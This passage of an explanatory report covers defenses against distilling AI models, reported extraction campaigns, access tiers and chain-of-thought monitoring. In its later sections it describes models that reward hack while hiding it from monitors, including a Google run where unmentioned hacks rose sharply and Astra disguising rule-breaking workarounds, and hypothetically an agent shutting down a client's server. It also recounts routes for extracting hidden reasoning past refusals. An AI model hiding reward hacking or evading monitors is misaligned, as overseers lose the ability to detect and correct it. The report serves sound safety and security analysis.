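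Even 70% accuracy is a large drop for this teacher, which normally gets about 87% of grade-school problems right. The traces also get worse. At a setting where the teacher scored 82%, a trace about saving for a wallet reads normally until its last lines, which call the saver "Stingy Betty". At 71%, a trace about a painter's sales opens with the word "fiber" several times and a statement that the model only handles a certain kind of software request. The trace then solves the problem correctly, but a customer who read the opening would have good reason to distrust the answer.

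### What happens after reinforcement learning

Javaheri and colleagues tested whether the damage lasts when the copier then trains the student with reinforcement learning. The three strengths they chose reduced the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% of its normal level. The scores below are average percentages on three sets of math problems.

| Traces used for distillation | Qwen 0.5B, before reinforcement learning | Qwen 0.5B, after | Llama 3B, before | Llama 3B, after |
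|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3 | 40.3 | 12.1 | 24.3 |
| Normal | 38.0 | 40.6 | 18.5 | 27.9 |
| Teacher 10% worse | 34.9 | 40.8 | 17.1 | 22.3 |
| Teacher 30% worse | 30.7 | 41.3 | 14.0 | 21.4 |
| Teacher 86% worse | 13.1 | 34.3 | – | – |

The two lower strengths no longer affected the Qwen student after reinforcement learning. The highest still lowered its score by six points, which Javaheri and colleagues attribute to a very bad teacher. That teacher had lost 86% of its accuracy, and no provider could sell such a model.

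But even normal traces helped this student little, adding only 0.3 points to the 40.3% it reached with reinforcement learning alone. The Llama student is a better test because normal traces added 3.6 points. With the defense on, it scored two to three points lower than it would have with no teacher. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that it too may simply have had a worse teacher, but the copier loses the benefit either way.

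The main objection to the method is therefore that it makes the teacher less accurate. Settings at which the teacher lost less than 10% of its accuracy didn't noticeably hurt the Llama student, even before reinforcement learning.

### Copiers who clean their data

In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) object that most tests assume a copier who asks each question once and trains on whatever comes back. They want every test to specify how many queries the copier can make, how many different questions the copier has, and what the service allows, such as seeing probabilities or choosing how a reply begins. They also want the limits to reflect a real copier's resources, and the provider to repeat the test whenever its service changes.

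They applied this to antidistillation sampling with 5,231 grade-school math problems. First they deleted repeated passages from the traces, which was enough to make the student better than it had been before distillation at every setting that left the teacher with at least 70% accuracy. Then they allowed an average of two queries per problem and asked the teacher again when an answer was wrong. The student recovered almost completely at the three mildest settings.

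Finally, they made every reply begin with "First". This added about five more points, because a sensible first word makes the rest of the trace less noisy. DeepSeek's service lets customers choose how a reply starts. Anthropic removed this option starting with Claude Opus 4.6.

Libon and colleagues also suggest that it is fair to allow a copier at least as many queries as a customer would need, since a customer who gets a wrong answer will try again. If each attempt had an independent 70% chance of success, a customer would need 1/0.7, or about 1.4, queries per problem on average. A stronger defense causes more wrong answers, which raises the copier's allowance. At the stronger settings they tested, this allowance restored nearly all of the student's accuracy. The copier also has an advantage over the customer, since someone with a set of solved problems knows which answers to reject.

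Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, studied a copier who makes no extra queries but gives some traces more weight than others. For each trace, the copier computes

v = −⟨∇L, ∇log p(trace)⟩,

where L is the student's loss on problems set aside for this purpose. A high v means that a small training step on the trace would make the student better at those problems. The copier then weights each trace in proportion to exp(ηv), where η controls how selective the training is. Apart from the minus sign, this is the inner product that Savani and colleagues used to choose harmful tokens. The copier can thus turn the defender's own calculation around to find the traces that still teach something, and can use the real student where the defender had to guess with a proxy.

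Allouah and colleagues also propose a cheaper defense, called product of experts. It draws each token with probability proportional to

p_teacher^(1−γ) · p_proxy^γ,

where γ is between 0 and 1. If the teacher finds a token much more likely than the proxy does, the token probably reflects something that the proxy hasn't learned, and the formula makes it rarer. In the main test on grade-school problems γ was 0.65, so the small proxy counted for more than the teacher. The table gives accuracy in percent.

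| Problems | Defense | Teacher | Student, equal weights | Student, chosen weights | Generation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade school | None | 87 | 57 | 57 | 1× |
| Grade school | Antidistillation sampling | 82 | 34 | 52 | 2.9× |
| Grade school | Product of experts | 82 | 39 | 49 | 1.6× |
| Competition | None | 62 | 15 | 15 | 1× |
| Competition | Antidistillation sampling | 61 | 9 | 13 | 3.9× |
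| Competition | Product of experts | 60 | 9 | 13 | 2.3× |

Antidistillation sampling lowered the student's accuracy on grade-school problems by 23 points against equal weights, but by five against chosen weights, about as much as the teacher lost. Product of experts did slightly better, and a language model that judged whether a reader could check each step rated its traces higher. Still, giving up six points of the provider's own accuracy to lower a copier's by seven is a poor trade. The trade looks better on competition problems, but the student gained so little from the teacher there that there were only a few points to remove.

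### Retraining, rewriting and removing

Antidistillation sampling runs extra models for every token. *DOGe* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by retraining the teacher's last layer once. The training rewards correct answers and also pushes the teacher's token probabilities away from those of proxy students. That push applies only to the reasoning, so the final answer should stay intact. Training takes 100 steps, after which the model runs at its usual speed.

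The teacher's accuracy changed by no more than about two and a half points on any of four tests, while students scored 8 to 39 points lower. A typical defended trace had more expressions of doubt and more redundant checks. In a failure that Li and colleagues call rare, the trace mixed languages and made no sense. The strength of the defense is also hard to set. At a third of the chosen strength, it gave modest protection, and at about three times the chosen strength, the accuracy of both teacher and student fell to near zero.

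The size of the effect is also unclear because the paper describes its baseline student in two ways, as distilled from the normal teacher and as not distilled at all. If the baseline wasn't distilled, training on the defended traces made students worse, and a copier would notice and stop using them. Li and colleagues didn't test a copier who cleans the data or continues training with reinforcement learning.

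In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) had a second model rewrite each finished trace. To choose its instruction, they had a third model propose candidates and scored each by how badly proxy students performed after training on the rewritten traces. With the best instruction, a Llama student's accuracy on grade-school problems fell from 57.7% to 8.6%. The teacher's accuracy rose from 88.8% to 91.6% because the much larger rewriting model corrected some of its mistakes. Paraphrasing the traces before training lowered the student's accuracy further, as did a training method that emphasizes the most informative steps.

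On this set, the method mostly deleted the reasoning, which undercuts what looks like the best result of all. Allouah and colleagues checked the 5,231 rewritten examples that Ma and colleagues had published for these problems. The median length had fallen from 240 words to two, and 72% of the examples had five words or fewer. That would explain why neither countermeasure worked, since a two-word trace has no steps to rephrase or emphasize. A customer would also get an answer with almost no explanation, although Ma and colleagues had set out to preserve the meaning of the whole response.

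*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) compared simpler measures using one teacher and one student, both Qwen models, and 10,000 questions. Paraphrasing the replies with another model did not protect them, and it broke some of the code that customers would have received. Replacing 30% of replies with deliberately wrong ones made the student slightly worse at conversation but hardly affected its math or coding. Of the nine settings, only removing the reasoning seriously harmed the student's performance, and only in math.

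| Method | Effect on the teacher's output | Effect on the student |
|---|---|---|
| DOGe | Between 2.4 points worse and 2.1 points better on the tests reported | 8 to 39 points worse |
| Trace rewriting | Slightly more accurate, but most of the reasoning gone in the published examples | 57.7% to 8.6% on grade-school math |
| Paraphrasing, strongest setting | 8% worse at math, 12% worse at coding | 67.8% to 69.4% on competition math |
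| Wrong replies, 30% | 24% worse at math | 67.8% to 66.6% |
| Limit of 512 tokens | 13% worse at math | 67.8% to 64.4% |
| Removing the reasoning | 84% worse at math | 67.8% to 31.4%, with coding unharmed |

The 84% figure is suspicious because Jiang describes a filter that removes the reasoning after the model has finished, which shouldn't change the answer. The filter probably also removed or damaged many answers, which would have hurt the student too.

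The student may also have been too good at math to benefit from distillation. Zhang and colleagues measured the same Qwen model at 71.2% on this set of problems before any further training, above the 67.8% it reached here after undefended distillation. The two studies may have scored answers differently, but if distillation didn't improve the student's math, there was no benefit for a defense to remove.

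### The steps that teach a reader also teach a student

Javaheri and colleagues think methods of this kind are bound to fail because the same text is useful to both readers and copiers. A researcher might ask for a proof to use in a paper, and a copier might ask for the same proof to use as training material. The provider sees the same request in both cases. The researcher needs the steps to follow the proof, and a student model learns from those steps how to construct one, so leaving them out makes the proof less useful to both.

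This claim is unproven, and it could be wrong because people and neural networks learn from text differently. A reader skips over an odd word, but training adjusts the student's weights for every token. In experiments on subliminal learning, lists of numbers passed on a fondness for a particular animal, which shows that text can change a student in ways no reader would notice. A trace that is clear to readers but poor for training a student is therefore conceivable.

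But if a defense harms the student model through the exact choice of words, a copier can have another model reword the text before training. Jiang's experiment suggests that rewording would weaken the student little, if at all, since the student did as well with paraphrased replies as with the originals. To survive rewording, a defense has to change what the text means, which also affects readers.

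The argument is weaker where the reader doesn't need the steps. Someone who asks for the greatest common divisor of two numbers may want only the number, and a provider can withhold the working with little loss to that customer. Code is harder to protect because a working program already contains its method, which may be why Jiang's student coded just as well without the reasoning.

A provider could also refuse to answer questions in one dangerous field and accept the loss to readers. According to Javaheri and colleagues, Anthropic has safeguards that stop Claude Fable 5 from answering cybersecurity questions, and these reportedly defeated a rival's attempt to copy its skills in that area. A refusal leaves the copier no answer to clean or reword, but it also gives no help to people who defend computer systems, so the approach makes sense only where the danger outweighs their loss. Refusals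 may not protect every relevant skill, since a student model can still learn general programming from the questions that the original model does answer.

The figures so far give little support to the argument that an imperfect defense is worthwhile if it makes copying more expensive. Zhang and colleagues paid $173 for 10,000 queries to GPT-5.4 mini, so a copier who had to ask everything twice would pay another $173. The provider would spend 1.6 to 3.9 times as long generating each reply, for every customer. Showing a summary instead of the trace is a better way to make copying more expensive, because the copier has to expand the summaries and the provider's answers get no worse.

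### Marking text to prove copying later

A watermark can provide evidence of copying but doesn't prevent it. The provider hides a pattern in the output of its model, the teacher, and a student model trained on that output learns the pattern. Ma and colleagues inserted a short made-up association, of the form "trigger = target", into 10% of the teacher's traces. To check a suspect model, the provider asks it about the trigger and sees whether it produces the target.

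With 20 questions, the test identified students in at least 99% of trials for all three models. With five questions, it identified two of them almost every time but the third in only 55% of trials. The highest false-alarm rate for models that hadn't learned from the teacher was 2%, and most settings had none. But each setting had only 100 trials, and a true rate of about 3% could still produce no false alarms in that many, so a provider would need a longer test before accusing another company.

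Older watermarks did worse in the same comparison. One that replaces words with synonyms raised false alarms in at least 76% of trials. Another, which makes a preselected group of tokens more likely, was never detected in the two Llama students, but it was detected in 88% of trials with a Qwen student and 20 questions.

Ma and colleagues also tried to remove their watermark by paraphrasing the traces, deleting the text around every equals sign, and using a training method designed to remove statistical watermarks. The mark remained detectable each time, and the student got worse at math. But they tested only one teacher and assumed that the copier didn't know what to look for. They also focused on ordinary distillation, so it is uncertain whether the mark would survive long reinforcement learning or a large mixture of other data.

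A planted association is better evidence of copying than a similar style. The resemblance between Kimi-K3's replies and Claude's had several innocent explanations, but two models are very unlikely to learn the same arbitrary pair independently. But a match shows only that the marked text was in the training data. If customers had posted it online, a company could have collected it without using the provider's service.

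Fingerprints identify a model rather than its text. They help the owner of a published model recognize it after someone else has retrained it. A student model that learned only from another model's text has its own weights, so it wouldn't inherit, for example, the geometric signature that Finlayson and colleagues found in a model's last layer. A fingerprint is useful against distillation only if the student can learn it from the text, and then it has to meet the same tests as a watermark.

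### Looking at many queries together

A provider can learn little about a person from one request for a proof, but thousands of requests that systematically cover every branch of competition mathematics are more suspicious, particularly if they come from connected accounts. Javaheri and colleagues therefore recommend looking for copying across groups of queries, a method that doesn't change the answers ordinary customers get.

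This could also catch copiers who never train on the model's text, such as those who use it to grade their own model's work. It could help against other kinds of misuse too. Javaheri and colleagues mention an automated attack that finds ways around a model's safeguards by sending it many slightly different prompts.

The method's known successes so far are mostly large campaigns that providers uncovered after the fact, and Javaheri and colleagues think current systems probably recognize such campaigns only in hindsight. It is hard to tell which queries belong together when the operators use many accounts in different places. At four prompts per account, the average on the busiest days of the July 2026 campaign, a copier could collect 10,000 examples with 2,500 accounts. A school whose pupils all ask about the same homework would produce a similar pattern, and the provider would have to tell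 the two apart before the copier had finished.

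## Who should be allowed to see what?

Making text hard to copy usually makes it worse for customers too, so providers rely mostly on controlling who sees it. An access tier is a level of permission that determines which outputs and internals a group of users may see.

### The tiers that exist

People who use a public chat service see the replies and sometimes a summary of the reasoning. Developers who connect their own software also get token counts and, from the main providers, an encrypted copy of the reasoning trace. Neither group gets the trace in readable form. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad.

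Some customers get more access after the provider checks who they are. OpenAI may require this check before it shows summaries from its latest models. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company also gave its Astra model its first "critical" cybersecurity rating, judging that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the restriction that followed. This kind of verification lets a customer get the model to do more, but doesn't give them the raw trace.

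Outside evaluators have no standard level of access. Depending on their agreement with the company, they can have anything from ordinary access to full traces or the network itself. The company's staff and monitoring software can read traces, although a careful company would limit staff access to those who need it.

The table compares these tiers with the four things an outsider might recover. It assumes that the repairs providers made in the summer of 2026 still work.

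| Who | What they see | Exact trace | Gist | Capability | Internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public chat user | Replies, some summaries, delays | Rarely, by tricking the model | Often, if the reply explains itself | Yes, but collecting text is slow | Almost nothing |
| Ordinary developer | The same, plus token counts and encrypted traces | Rarely | Often | Yes, in bulk | Trace length, and a little more where probabilities are available |
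| Verified customer | The same, with stronger tools or fewer refusals | Rarely | Often, including in restricted fields | Yes, including in restricted fields | The same as an ordinary developer |
| Outside evaluator | Whatever the agreement allows | Yes, if it includes traces | Yes, if it includes traces | Depends on how much they can take away | Only if it includes them |
| Authorized staff | Whatever their job requires, up to everything | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

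Cloud companies don't fit neatly into any row. A customer who uses Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service sends requests to Amazon, not Anthropic. Amazon promises not to share these customers' inputs and outputs with the companies that make the models, according to *Adversarial Distillation* by Remler and Hayum (2026) of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. This promise protects customers' privacy, but it also means Anthropic may not see someone copying its model through Bedrock.

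### How much copying have companies reported?

Anthropic's February 2026 report has the most detail. Of the 16 million exchanges it described, MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Anthropic says MiniMax wanted Claude's skill at coding and using software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

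DeepSeek's campaign was the smallest but the most relevant to hidden reasoning. Some of its prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished response and write it out step by step. This resembles trace inversion, except that the target model itself reconstructs the reasoning. The result is a new explanation, not the hidden trace, and Lee and colleagues found that explanations written to reach a known answer can make poor training text. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers.

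The same month, Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at extracting reasoning, but didn't name the company behind it. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from OpenAI's models automatically and had used third-party services to hide where the requests came from.

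Nathan Lambert of the research institute Ai2, cited by Remler and Hayum, estimates that the exchanges Anthropic reported totaled between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens. By comparison, DeepSeek had used an estimated 6.4 billion to fine-tune R1. But if Lambert's total counts inputs as well as outputs, a large part of it may be repetition, because coding agents resend the whole conversation with each request.

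On September 8, 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory, AA26-251A. According to MeriTalk, the agencies accused six Chinese companies of taking billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The companies were DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reported that the agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) quotes the agencies calling distillation the "critical core" of the companies' strategy for developing models.

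Since distillation itself is legitimate, the accusations are about how the companies got access. Anthropic says they used fraudulent accounts to get around its restrictions. Johnson's article on the July campaign against OpenAI contains no reply from Moonshot.

Outsiders can't check much of the evidence against the companies. Anthropic lists the kinds of evidence it used, including IP addresses, request metadata and reports from other companies. It also says it traced some DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers. But its February post contains no logs, and the one sample prompt in it is an approximation.

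It is also unclear how much the copying helped. Remler and Hayum explain that to measure this, researchers would have to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the copied data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Toner testified to the Senate that public information doesn't show how much distillation has contributed to Chinese progress, but she thought it unlikely to be the main factor.

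### Three rules for setting tiers

A tier is no safer than the weakest model or account that can reach the same secrets. Panfilov and colleagues showed that a strong model's refusals were useless once a weaker model would read out the strong model's reasoning. Averages hide this weakness. If 0.2% of attacks succeed on each of nine routes to a trace and half succeed on a tenth, the average success rate is about 5%, but an attacker who finds the tenth route will succeed half the time.

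Anthropic has since adopted rules that follow from this. According to 许, older Claude models can no longer read the reasoning of newer ones, and only the organization that made a request can use the reasoning Claude Sonnet 5.5 produced for that request. Developers with accounts created after August 31, 2026 also can't edit the earlier conversation when they use Claude Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5. But a provider has to apply such rules everywhere it sells a model. Javaheri and colleagues could still extract OpenAI's traces through Microsoft's cloud service after the flaw had been fixed elsewhere.

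Per-account limits fail when people pool accounts. The campaigns Anthropic described averaged about 670 exchanges per account. If Anthropic had allowed only 100 per account, the same campaigns would have needed 160,000 accounts instead of 24,000. That would have been inconvenient, but one reseller was running more than 20,000 accounts at once. The limit would also have blocked an honest developer whose software sends several hundred requests in an afternoon.

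Remler and Hayum describe a mature market for such accounts in China. The most popular reseller of Claude access has recorded more than 50,000 transactions, and a service called CloseAI lists bans as an ordinary business expense. OpenAI has been taking action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to Webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026), yet the activity increased significantly over the summer.

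A limit works better when it applies to something hard to duplicate, such as a verified organization. A provider can also penalize failed attempts. Anthropic now gives a smaller allowance to accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning, and charges for the requests it blocks. It has banned some accounts within two hours of an attack. After these changes, copiers extracted 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). Anthropic describes the evidence as early. It can count only the extraction it detects, so an undetected campaign would make the defenses look better than they are.

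Anything shown to one customer may reach others. A provider can cancel an account, but it can't recall text that someone has already copied. Suppose each recipient of raw traces has a 1% chance of leaking or reselling some of them in a year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak that year is then about 5% with five recipients and 87% with 200. A provider with many trusted customers should therefore plan for a leak, even if it chooses them carefully.

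How much a leak matters depends on what it exposes. A few hundred traces would be of little use to someone who needs 10,000 to copy a model, but a single trace can expose a password. Limiting the number of traces people can see therefore helps protect a model's capability but does almost nothing to protect private information.

### The case for restriction

The Frontier Model Forum argues that copies of a model lack the original's safeguards. It also warns that copying is hard to recognize, because ordinary customers also ask models to explain their reasoning, criticize someone else's reasoning or grade answers. That supports withholding the most valuable text from everyone, since a provider can't reliably tell which customers would misuse it.

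Remler and Hayum add that competitive companies wouldn't invest so much in copying if it weren't worthwhile. This is a fair inference about copying in general, but a weaker argument for hiding traces, because most of the exchanges Anthropic reported used ordinary replies. The best evidence that exact traces matter is still OpenAI's experiment on security tasks.

Governments could also act against the copiers without reducing what other customers see. Remler and Hayum want US regulators to confirm that companies may share signs of copying without breaking antitrust or privacy law. Companies would then pool hashes, or fingerprints, of suspicious prompts to spot one campaign spread over several services. But a copier can change a prompt's hash by rewording the prompt with a free model. The system would therefore need fingerprints that stay similar when the wording changes, and those are more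 likely to match innocent prompts.

Remler and Hayum also propose sanctions, starting with the resellers. US export rules don't currently control access to a model over the internet, so blacklisting a company might not stop American providers from serving it. Remler and Hayum would close that gap with an emergency presidential order, followed by legislation. The proposal in *Just Security* is similar, and its author co-wrote the legal analysis that Remler and Hayum drew on. It would begin by restricting exports to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and would cut them off from the US financial system only if they continued.

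The *Just Security* article acknowledges that China might retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals. It also addresses the charge that American companies are hypocritical, since they trained their own models on text scraped from the internet. Toner worries that a narrow focus on distillation could draw attention away from theft by hackers and insiders. Someone who steals a model's weights gets the whole model, which distillation cannot provide.

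### What restriction costs

Safeguards can also block customers who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic's software for detecting extraction blocks fewer than one legitimate request in 1,000, but an agent may send hundreds of requests during one job. If the rate were exactly one in 1,000 and the errors were independent, a job with 300 requests would have a 26% chance of at least one wrongful block. OpenAI warned that Astra's cyber safeguards might also stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the flagged action, but a task running in a developer's own software stops.

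Customers also lose the imperfect early warning that O'Shei values in reasoning traces, which gives them a chance to stop an agent before it does something destructive. A record of the agent's commands is only a partial substitute, because it shows each action after the agent has decided to take it.

Stephen Casper and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors who can only send inputs and read outputs may find failures but have trouble explaining them or ruling out others. Auditors with the weights can calculate which changes to an input are most likely to cause a failure, instead of guessing. They can also examine the hidden states, or briefly retrain the model to see whether it still has abilities that safety training only suppressed. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see documents about how the company built and tested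 the model.

They published this before OpenAI released o1, so their argument is mainly about weights and internal numbers, but it also applies to hidden traces. In the pentagon problem that Panfilov and colleagues examined, only the trace showed that Claude had recalled the answer before calculating. An auditor who saw only what a customer could see would have drawn the wrong conclusion about whether the model could solve new geometry problems.

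### Middle courses

A company could show raw traces to a few vetted evaluators. Toner suggests that auditors work inside the company's own facilities under a nondisclosure agreement, where they could check sensitive material without taking it away. She points out that most of what the public needs to know about a model isn't a trade secret. This information includes the results of risk tests, the goals the company trained the model to pursue and the company's reasons for thinking its safeguards are good enough. An evaluator could use the traces to check these claims and publish only the findings.

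Reading on site makes bulk copying impractical. Someone who read 50 traces a day would need 200 working days to get through 10,000. But some evaluations involve searching thousands of traces. For these, the evaluator could run their own software on the company's computers and take out only the results, with a log of every search and a limit on how much text leaves.

A company can learn from the log what the evaluator is looking for, and could then train its model to pass the test. It could also stop inviting evaluators who found embarrassing problems. An outside body that chose the evaluators and kept the logs sealed until the evaluations were finished would reduce both risks, but the company would have to trust one more organization with its secrets.

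Customers could have more limited access, with the provider checking the traces for them. For example, the provider might test for signs that an agent is ignoring its instructions and send the customer a yes or no. Each reply reveals at most one bit about the trace. The provider would have to write the tests, because customers who wrote their own could recover a hidden 128-bit key with 128 questions, each asking about one bit.

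A provider could also decide by subject which traces to show. It would give away little by showing traces on school mathematics, where a free model's traces trained a student model as well as Claude's did. It could keep hiding traces about cybersecurity or dangerous biology. But a model's habits of planning and checking carry over between subjects, and software that sorts requests by subject will make mistakes. A trace on a harmless subject can also contain someone's private data, so this option suits customers who supplied everything the model read.

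### A cybersecurity firm asks for raw reasoning

Suppose a firm uses AI agents to test its clients' networks for weaknesses. One agent shuts down a client's server, and the firm asks the provider for the raw reasoning of all its agents to find out what happened and prevent it from happening again.

The firm is a verified customer, so it already has the agent's commands, replies and any summaries. The firm can use these to answer many of its questions. For example, it can confirm that a reported weakness is real by repeating the attack. But a summary may leave out the sentence that explains why the agent shut down the server.

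If the firm received full traces, it would move to the evaluator's row of the table. It would see the exact reasoning and the gist, and only the network's internals would stay hidden. Its traces would also be on security tasks, where OpenAI found traces most useful for training. If 100 agents each wrote five traces a day, the firm would have 10,000 in 20 days, as many as Zhang and colleagues used to train a student model. The firm might not want to build a model, but a thief who broke into its systems could sell the traces to someone who did.

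The provider should check the organization and its clients, not just an email address, because Anthropic named security research programs among the routes people most often exploit to set up fraudulent accounts. Verification alone wouldn't be enough, though. Any limit should cover the whole firm, because 50 employees with separate allowances could pool what they collect. The provider should also assume that the least careful employee will eventually leak whatever they can download.

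The provider could reasonably refuse the bulk request but let a named analyst read the traces from the failed session. The analyst would use a viewer on the provider's system that recorded what they opened and blocked downloads. They could still photograph the screen, but one session would be of little use for training. If the firm later won a contract to test a model before release, it could apply for an evaluator's access for that job, under an agreement that ended when the job did.

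The firm could use the viewer to learn why the server was shut down, but only after it had happened. To catch the next shutdown in time, the firm would need the provider to check the agents' traces while they worked and warn it when an agent planned to turn off a machine. The firm would then depend on the provider to choose the right warning signs and keep checking for them.

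## Does safety monitoring depend on keeping the reasoning secret?

A monitor is a person or program that looks for harmful behavior. A provider needs one to warn a customer that an agent is about to turn off a server, and the agent may mention that plan only in its reasoning trace. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says that monitoring traces can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs.

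Three kinds of secrecy could matter to a safety monitor, and a company can lose any one of them and keep the others. It can hide reasoning traces from the public. It can keep the traces out of training, so that no reward or penalty depends on what they contain. It can also hide how the monitor works from both the public and the model.

### Hiding traces from the public

A monitor can still work if the reasoning leaks. DeepSeek-R1 shows its traces to everyone, and a monitor can read them as easily as hidden ones. OpenAI's 2024 argument for secrecy was about later traces, which a company has less reason to polish if customers never see them. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, writes that the company hid o1-preview's reasoning to protect it from "supervision pressure", and that preventing distillation was a secondary reason.

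Leaks could bring that pressure back. If an extracted trace showed a model calling a customer's question stupid before politely answering it, the company could penalize insults in traces. The next model's traces would contain fewer insults, but the model might treat customers no better, and a monitor looking for hostility would have less evidence. Even without such a penalty, engineers who expect traces to leak might pick training examples with tidier reasoning.

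The extraction campaign of July 2026 could have had this effect on OpenAI. The fixes the company announced restrict who can read a trace but don't change how the model writes it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published that September, says the company is "fairly confident" that its training put no significant direct grading pressure on traces. This is weak evidence against such an effect, because Astra's training was probably well under way by July. Any effect would be more likely to appear in later models.

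Secrecy matters more directly when a company checks only the model's answers. Panfilov and colleagues extracted hazardous information from traces even when the visible reply had safely refused the request. A filter that checked only the reply would have missed it. OpenAI's main safety benchmarks for Astra score the model's response and actions, so a refusal would presumably pass even if the trace contained hazardous information. That is reasonable while the trace stays hidden, but anyone who extracts the trace can get the information the model refused to give.

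A provider can fix this without changing how it trains the model, by running the filter on the trace too and deleting any trace that contains dangerous detail instead of sending the customer an encrypted copy. The model would then lose its earlier reasoning on that request, which hardly matters if it has refused.

Hiding traces can also make outside monitoring harder. When Apollo Research tested Astra for deception, it had to compare Astra with GPT-5.5 because it had no access to the traces of the newer GPT-5.6 Sol.

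### Keeping traces out of training

If training penalizes a model for describing a forbidden shortcut in its trace, the model can avoid the penalty either by stopping using the shortcut or by continuing to use it without mentioning it.

Google applied such a penalty by accident in one small training run, which didn't contribute to any product. The run penalized reward hacking, in which a model takes shortcuts to get a good score without doing the task properly. For example, a model might copy the expected answers into a program so that it passes its tests. The penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents the safety work on one of the company's models, and the details are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

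*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results showing that, over the course of training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. A monitor that counted those words would have shown a large improvement even though the behavior got worse. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

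These figures measure different things. If the signs in the solutions reliably indicate the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Hacks the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. Much of the 61% drop must therefore have come from the model writing less about each hack or using milder words. A monitor that needed only one clear mention would still have had a chance of catching nearly two-thirds of the hacks.

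In a comparable run without visible reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the decline. This is only one comparison between small runs, and a larger model or a longer run might behave differently. Google treats the incident as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

OpenAI also tries not to supervise reasoning, according to Pachocki. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) list "norms around chain of thought" among the highlights of their safety team's work at Google DeepMind. But outsiders can't easily check whether a company follows such norms, and Google's incident shows that a company can break its own rule without meaning to.

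A company could also apply the pressure by hand. If its monitor finds reward hacking in a trace and the engineers adjust the training until the alarms stop, they are selecting for clean traces even though the reward function doesn't. The model they keep may still be reward hacking. They can reduce this risk by using the alarm to find the fault in the task, then checking the model's actions to see whether the repair worked.

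### Rewarding only the answer still changes the trace

Even if a grader never sees a trace, training on answers changes how the model writes its traces. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, each question x with a sampled trace t and answer y changes the model's weights in proportion to

R(y) · [∇ log p(t|x) + ∇ log p(y|x,t)].

The reward R(y) depends only on the answer. The first term in the brackets is the change that makes the trace more likely, and the second is the change that makes the answer more likely after that trace. The reward multiplies both, so training reinforces whatever traces tend to come before high-reward answers.

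Suppose a grader reads only a model's replies and withholds the reward when the model admits to skipping a test. The model admits it in half of its replies when its trace mentions the skipped test, but in only one in ten when the trace doesn't. Traces that leave out the skipped test are then rewarded 90% of the time, compared with 50% for the others, so training makes them more common even though the grader never reads the traces.

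Training on replies may also change the traces, because the same network writes both. If a model learns never to use certain words in its replies, it may avoid them in its traces too.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) lists such indirect effects as one of four threats to this kind of monitoring. The others are direct pressure on traces, a drift away from readable English, and a shift toward reasoning that the model doesn't write down. Pachocki says that a model whose reasoning goes unsupervised has no *direct* incentive to hide bad intentions there, which doesn't rule out indirect ones.

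He also describes how training for results can change the reasoning itself. If a model has learned to think in acceptable ways and is then trained hard on very difficult goals, it may learn to distort those thoughts until they justify whatever achieves the goal. OpenAI found something similar in Astra. In coding tasks that required breaking a rule, Astra often described its workaround as an ordinary way to organize the code, while GPT-5.6 Sol more often described its own as bypassing the rule. OpenAI doesn't take this as proof of deliberate concealment, but a monitor could more easily miss the workaround from Astra's description.

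It is unclear how strong the indirect effect usually is. Google's comparison run suggests that it can be weak, since mentions of hacking held steady when the model's reasoning was hidden. But commercial models get far more training than the model in that small run, and in much of that training their replies are graded for safety and politeness.

It is also getting harder to tell which text is reasoning. Pachocki points out that models now reason while they talk to people, use tools and send messages to other AI agents, and that companies have to supervise many of these exchanges. If one agent works out a plan in a message to another, a company that grades the message is also grading part of the reasoning.

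### Hiding how the monitor works

In the nineteenth century, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Designs tend to leak and take a long time to replace, while a key is short and quick to change. Keeping the design private does no harm, as long as the cipher's security doesn't depend on it.

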